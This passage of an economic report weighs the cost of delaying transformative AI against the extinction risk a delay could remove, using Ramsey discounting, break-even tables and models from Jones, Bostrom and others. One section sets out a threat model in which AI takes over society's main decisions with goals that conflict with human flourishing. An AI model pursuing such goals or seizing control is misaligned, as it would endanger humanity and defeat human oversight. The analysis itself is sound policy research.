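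The specialists also had ordinary growth in mind, forecasting 1.7 percent on average. More than three quarters of them could accept an overall discount rate of 2 percent, which would make the dollar loss infinite even if AI raised growth only to 5 percent. Most of them also did not apply the Ramsey rule mechanically. Their own values for rho, gamma and growth implied an average rate of 3.5 percent, but they recommended 2.3 percent, and many of their comments mentioned uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature.

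Clancy instead uses a discount rate of 2 percent a year to account for the chance that past trends stop being a guide to the future. Clancy also mentions that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses 1.4 percent to cover the similar risk that catastrophe, political instability or a change in the economy wipes out the expected gains.

The 2 percent discount rate doesn't carry over directly to a delay in AI, because 1.6 points of it reflect the chance that transformative AI arrives unexpectedly and the model stops applying. This calculation starts from AI's arrival, so those points drop out. That leaves only about 0.4 percent for extinction from other causes and for other economic breaks. With a gamma of 1, the lower rate would raise the loss from 8.0 to 40.

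But we have little reason to expect the world to become easier to predict once AI has transformed it. An economy that grows by 18 percent a year grows as much in a decade as ours does in 90 years, with comparable political and technological upheaval. If the chance of a break were 5 percent a year after the transition, the loss would be 3.2 with a gamma of 1. With a gamma of 2, it would be about 0.70, compared with 0.87 at a rate of 0.4 percent.

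Extinction would erase the effects of a delay, but other major breaks might not. After a second acceleration, for example, a society that started late might still be behind, and discounting for that break would leave a real loss out of the total. So 5 percent seems too high as a central value for rho, even if the chance of some major break is that large. A value between 0.5 and 2 percent is easier to defend, though the estimated cost of delay still varies fourfold across that range when gamma is 1.

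### Who would have received the income?

The formula uses the average income for everyone, but gamma applies to income differences between people as well as between years. Suppose nine people live on $20,000 a year and a tenth, who owns machines, lives on $200,000. A delay costs them $3,800 in total, or 1 percent of their combined income. The table measures the harm in years of consumption for a person on $20,000.

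| Who loses the $3,800 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The nine poorer people, equally | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| All ten, in proportion to income | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| The owner of the machines | 0.019 | 0.0019 |

The loss in dollars is the same in every row, but the harm in the first row is ten times that in the last if gamma is 1, and a hundred times if gamma is 2. Davidson assumes that everyone gains by the same percentage, as in the middle row, when he estimates the value of research. He lists this assumption as a reason the estimate may be too high, because the rich might gain more.

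Full automation makes the last row a serious possibility. When machines do all the work, the income goes first to their owners, and other people share in it only through taxes, wide ownership or lower prices. If most of the gains would have gone to a few people who were already rich, an estimate of the harm from a delay based on average income is far too high. Workers whose wages would have fallen might even benefit from the delay.

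The opposite case is growth that reaches the world's poor. The World Bank suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. Generative AI also puts a smaller share of existing jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries (4.5 percent) than in rich ones (14.2 percent).

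A high gamma shifts the harm of a delay from people who are already comfortable to people who are poor now, as long as the poor would have shared in the growth. With a gamma of 2 and a rho of 2 percent, anyone who misses a year of 18 percent growth suffers a loss worth 0.80 years of their own present consumption. But a dollar does far more good for someone who lives on $4,200 a year than for someone who lives on $50,000. Measured in the richer person's years of consumption, the richer person loses 0.80 years and the poorer one 9.5. With a gamma of 1, each would lose 8.0.

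Weights this steep are controversial. Equitable Growth limits them to between 0.2 and 5, so a dollar for the poorest person counts at most 25 times as much as a dollar for the richest. Without limits, a dollar for someone on $4,200 would count 24 times as much as a dollar for someone on $100,000 with a gamma of 1, and nearly 570 times as much with a gamma of 2. Hammitt (2026) argues that no objective method exists for comparing wellbeing between people, and that every way of estimating such weights rests on strong assumptions. If so, analysts have to choose the weights by judgement, but they could report the loss separately for rich and poor so that readers can apply their own weights.

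## How much risk would a delay have to remove to be worth its cost?

Most people who want to delay transformative AI want time to make it safer. Whether the delay is worth the lost income depends on how much danger it removes. Economists mostly measure that danger as the chance of human extinction, which they can compare directly with lost income because extinction would end all later wellbeing.

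### A break-even for one year

Suppose AI-driven growth of 18 percent a year is about to begin. Rho is 2 percent and utility is logarithmic, with a year of life at today's income worth 2 units. No published model gives a break-even for this case, so the figures here are new calculations:

1. Adding up all future years gives 2/ρ + g1/ρ², or 100 + 450 = 550 units for each person alive today, if later generations replace them one for one.
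2. A one-year delay costs 7.9 of those units, according to the formula for lost wellbeing.
3. Extinction costs all 550, so lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth 5.5 units.
4. Dividing 7.9 by 5.5 gives 1.4. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

With a gamma of 2, utility becomes 3 − 1/c, where c is income relative to today's. It still equals 2 at today's income, but it can never exceed 3. The future is worth 145 units and the delay reduces that by 0.78, so the break-even risk reduction falls to about 0.5 percentage points.

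The table repeats the calculation for 5 percent growth. The last column uses Jones's higher value for a year of life, which is six times a year's consumption instead of two.

| Growth with AI | Gamma | Value of the future | Cost of a one-year delay | Break-even, in percentage points | Break-even if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1 | 550 | 7.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 18% | 2 | 145 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
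| 5% | 1 | 225 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 2 | 136 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The discount rate, rho, limits all these figures. After a one-year delay, people get much the same future a year later, with a year of ordinary life before it. Discounting at 2 percent makes that future worth 2 percent less. The loss therefore can't exceed 2 percent of the future's value, however fast AI makes the economy grow, as long as life during the wait is worth living and the wait adds no dangers.

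A lower discount rate makes waiting easier to justify. With a rho of 0.5 percent, logarithmic utility and 18 percent growth, the cost of a one-year delay rises from 7.9 units to 32, but the value of the future rises proportionally more, from 550 to 7,600, so the risk reduction needed to break even falls to 0.4 percentage points. People who care a lot about distant generations should therefore be more willing to accept a delay, even though they count a larger loss from it.

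The break-even also falls as AI becomes more dangerous. In the first row, it is 1.3 points at an initial risk of 10 percent, 1.1 points at 20 percent and about half a point at 50 percent. In the cases where AI would have killed people, they lose nothing from a delay and live one more year.

A delay cannot remove more risk than AI poses. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent human disempowerment, ranging from under 0.01 percent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI. A group of forecasters with strong track records put the chance at 0.38 percent. If they are right, even a one-year delay that made AI perfectly safe would be worth its cost only in the last row of the table (with a year of life worth 2).

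### Using AI at all, or using it a year sooner

Jones asks whether people should use dangerous AI at all. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year it runs. People decide how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

Running AI is worthwhile as long as growth divided by risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Growth divided by risk is 10 here, and a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption today, but the value of life rises as people get richer.

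With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises slowly and reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. The optimal choice is then to run AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With a gamma of 2, the value of life reaches 10 once people are 57 percent richer, and the optimal choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

If the risk is 2 percent a year, growth divided by risk is 5, and people should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones admits that both risk figures are made up. The choice between using AI for 40 years and never using it can therefore depend on a difference in yearly risk that nobody knows how to measure.

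In a second model, people face all the risk when they adopt AI, and if they survive, growth stays higher forever. Without AI, growth is 2 percent. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
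| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

These limits are much higher than the break-evens for a delay because never having AI is much worse than getting it a year later. In the economy with 18 percent growth, the method used for the one-year delay implies that people should accept a risk of up to 73 percent with logarithmic utility, or 14 percent with a gamma of 2, if the alternative is never having AI. To get it one year sooner, they should accept up to an extra 1.4 or 0.54 percentage points, respectively. Someone can therefore agree with Jones that AI is worth a large gamble and still want to wait a year if that lowers the risk slightly. Jones similarly says in the conclusion that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can lower the risk any further.

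A delay would have to remove more risk if AI would also improve health. With 18 percent growth, a gamma of 2 and a year of life worth 6, counting the extra deaths from delaying an AI that halves the death rate would raise the break-even risk reduction from 0.23 points to at most about 0.6.

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* adds ordinary growth of 2 percent to the first model for the years when AI is off. This cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15 if utility is almost logarithmic, AI brings 10 percent growth and the yearly risk is 1 percent. With a gamma of 2, people should no longer run AI at all. Ordinary growth matters less when growth from AI is faster.

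The post then considers a six-month pause. AI would raise growth to 30 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and the pause would lower that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises the value of the future, by at most 3.27 percent, only when gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In the other cases, it lowers that value by up to about 0.4 percent.

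Higher curvature (gamma) makes the pause harder to justify here, although it lowers the break-even for a simple delay. This is probably because people with a high gamma would run AI for only a few years, which leaves little risk for a pause to remove. Cutting a yearly risk from 1 to 0.9 percent removes nearly a full percentage point of total risk over ten years of use, but only 0.2 percentage points over two.

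Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, and at first found that no pause was worthwhile unless risk fell quickly during it and either gamma or the discount rate was low. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, the program had sometimes settled on a local optimum, an answer better than those close to it but not the best overall. The corrected code finds more cases in which a pause is worthwhile, so the original conclusion was probably too strong. The model also assumes that risk falls simply because time passes, but Houlden notes that in practice someone would have to spend the pause on safety research.

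### What the extra time could change

Growiec and Prettner break the risk into steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p1 and takes over the main decisions in society with probability p2. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p3. If they don't, the AI may still fail to correct its goals when circumstances change, with probability p4. The chance of disaster is

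p1 × p2 × (p3 + (1 − p3) × p4)

With every probability at 50 percent, this comes to about 19 percent. Lowering p3 from 50 to 40 percent would reduce the total by 1.25 percentage points, roughly the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay with logarithmic utility and 18 percent growth. But safety research would have to solve a fifth of the initial alignment problem in that year, because AI that started out well could still fail later and threaten people.

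Growiec and Prettner find that, with realistic risk aversion, society should pay a great deal to lower the risk from transformative AI, and might do best to forgo the technology if some risk is unavoidable. The second result can be reversed only if utility has no upper limit, and even then society should pay a remarkable amount for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. This supports a delay only if the extra time makes safety research more successful, since society could spend more without waiting.

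A delay can be useful even if it doesn't make the AI safer, because people may learn in the meantime how dangerous the AI is. Jones cites *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which shows that adopting such a technology later can be best if some of its harm is hard to reverse. Gradual adoption could provide some of the same information while letting people enjoy part of the benefit sooner. It helps less if the main danger appears only at full scale.

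Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Suppose AI that would produce 18 percent growth is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 40 percent risk of extinction, and a year of testing would reveal which. With a gamma of 2, using the AI at once is worth 116 units per person and never using it is worth 125. Waiting for the test is worth about 135, because people would use the AI only if it turned out to be safe. With logarithmic utility, they would use it even at a 40 percent risk, so they would gain nothing by waiting a year for the test.

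### Can waiting add to the danger?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress can make people safer. It begins with dangers that depend on the current state of technology, such as the threat of nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons but poor defences. Each year in a dangerous state adds to the total risk. If later states are safer, getting through the dangerous ones quickly lowers the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe. If later states never become safe enough, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances.

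Growth may itself help bring about the safer states. As people get richer, they give up more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk can rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. In this model, long-term survival is possible only if gamma is above 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with a current extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, delaying all technology by one year would lower it by about 0.07 points. That loss is small compared with a break-even of 1.4 points, but it is at least a fifth of the 0.31 points in the last row of the table.

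Other dangers come from introducing something new. If two risky experiments are equally dangerous whether people run them together or a year apart, the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk. Jones's models have this property. If running them together is more dangerous, slower progress is safer, though people may offset the added danger by spending more on safety.

This argument applies only weakly to a delay in AI alone, because it concerns a change in the speed of all technology at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. People who want a delay usually hope for the reverse, with AI slowing down while safety research continues. The optimistic results also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner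 acknowledge may not be true.

### Engineered pandemics

Clancy does a similar calculation for a pause in science. The danger is that advances in biology will let terrorists design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. A one-year pause would delay that danger by a year, so people would face it for one year less.

Forecasters disagree widely about the yearly extinction risk once the danger begins. The answers of experienced forecasters in a large tournament imply a risk of 1 in 625,000, while those of specialists in the field imply 1 in 4,375.

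Clancy therefore asks how valuable the long-term future would have to be for a pause to break even, measuring that value in years of wellbeing for today's whole population at today's income.

| Forecasts | Simple model | Realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced forecasters | 91,000 years | 19,000 years |
| Specialists | 472 years | 95 years |

A pause is worthwhile if the future is worth more than the figure in the table. Higher incomes reduce the number of calendar years needed, because a year in a world ten times as rich counts as 2.2 of today's years. If income grows by 1 percent a year and the population stays constant, the future is worth 95 of today's years at a discount rate of 1.4 percent and 19,000 at a rate of 0.05 percent. People with fairly ordinary views about the future could therefore favour a pause if the specialists are right, but favouring one under the other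 forecasts would require an extraordinarily low discount rate. Clancy leans towards the experienced forecasters.

A pause in science would have to remove very little risk to be worth its cost, because the cost is small. In the realistic model, a lost year of science costs about 0.06 units per person alive today, compared with 7.9 units for a one-year delay to 18 percent growth. A delay in AI would have to remove far more risk, but estimates of extinction risk from AI are also far higher.

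Science may also help end the danger. The specialists' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of people will fall from 0.41 percent before 2050 to 0.13 percent afterwards. Clancy points out that research money moved quickly to AIDS and Covid-19 once they appeared. If new defences explain the expected fall, a pause in science would delay those defences as well as the danger.

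### People who would die during the wait

The models so far count everyone who will ever live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that an AI far more capable than any human could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. In this view, developing such an AI resembles risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

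People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Developing AI would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 more years gives an expected value of about 40 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

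That comparison is again between AI now and AI never. Bostrom goes on to let safety research lower the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting pays until the yearly fall in risk no longer makes up for the people who die before AI could save them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
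| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting reduces it too little, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough.

Results near the borderline are sensitive to the assumptions. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. If, in addition, people value extra years less the more they already have, it rises to 1.1 years.

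A bigger problem is that the model assumes 2.5 percent of people die every year, so that they live 40 more years on average. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today are decades from death, so fewer than a third as many of them would die during a short delay as the model assumes. If their death rate instead started at 0.8 percent and reached 1 percent as they aged, waiting would be worthwhile for between eight and nine years in the 8-month case. This figure is this report's own calculation, taken directly from the model's rule for when to stop waiting.

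Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, a loss the model leaves out. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the wider question for later work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this omission still makes a reckless conclusion look reasonable. Most people care about what happens to humanity after they die, and few would accept even a 1 percent risk of universal death in exchange for a thousand-year life. Haggstrom would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom's paper doesn't mention.

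Consent matters because people's interests differ. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have good reason to want AI sooner than the young and healthy do. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk. An ageing head of a company might therefore choose an earlier date than the public would.

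Bostrom says that if ordinary medicine produced effective anti-ageing treatments, it could make sense to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years, because most people would still be alive to benefit. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, so its short waiting times depend partly on a pessimistic view of medicine without very advanced AI.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Proposals from within the industry involve much shorter delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would combine the wait with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

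If the wait delayed AI-driven growth by the same number of days, it would cost 2.6 to 3.9 log points of income at 18 percent growth and 0.5 to 0.7 at 5 percent. The next table gives the break-evens for a 90-day delay, calculated the same way as for a one-year delay.

| Growth with AI | Break-even with a gamma of 1 | With a gamma of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.36 percentage points | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.08 |

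Whether 90 days could achieve this depends on how quickly testers can make the system safer. Bostrom expects safety to improve especially fast just after the most capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. In the paper's scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months. At that rate, 90 days would remove about a quarter of the risk. With 18 percent growth, the wait would be worth it if the initial risk was above 1.4 percent with logarithmic utility, or above 0.5 percent with a gamma of 2.

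If safety work instead lowered the risk by 10 percent a year, a 90-day delay would remove about a fortieth of it. For the delay to be worth its cost, the initial risk would then have to exceed about 12 percent, or 4.5 percent with a gamma of 2. Both the 10 percent and the 70 percent rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. The models Amodei wants to test would come before the system Bostrom has in mind, so the gain from studying them might be smaller.

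In Bostrom's scenarios, the best wait once the system exists is up to 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, and mostly between 3.6 months and 1.3 years if it is 20 percent. These waits are close to Amodei's range or somewhat longer, and a realistic death rate would lengthen them further.

A short wait late in development also avoids some of the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire. A long pause might become permanent, or chips might accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities when it ended. But even a short pause might shift work to military projects or to less careful countries, and the world would then lose some of the income without getting much of the safety.

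The proposed wait could also apply many times, once for each much stronger model. Four waits of 90 days add up to nearly a year, which would cost about 16 log points at the high growth rate if nothing accumulates in the meantime. Each later wait would have to remove about as much risk as the first to be worth its cost, and that would get harder if earlier tests had already caught the easiest problems to find.
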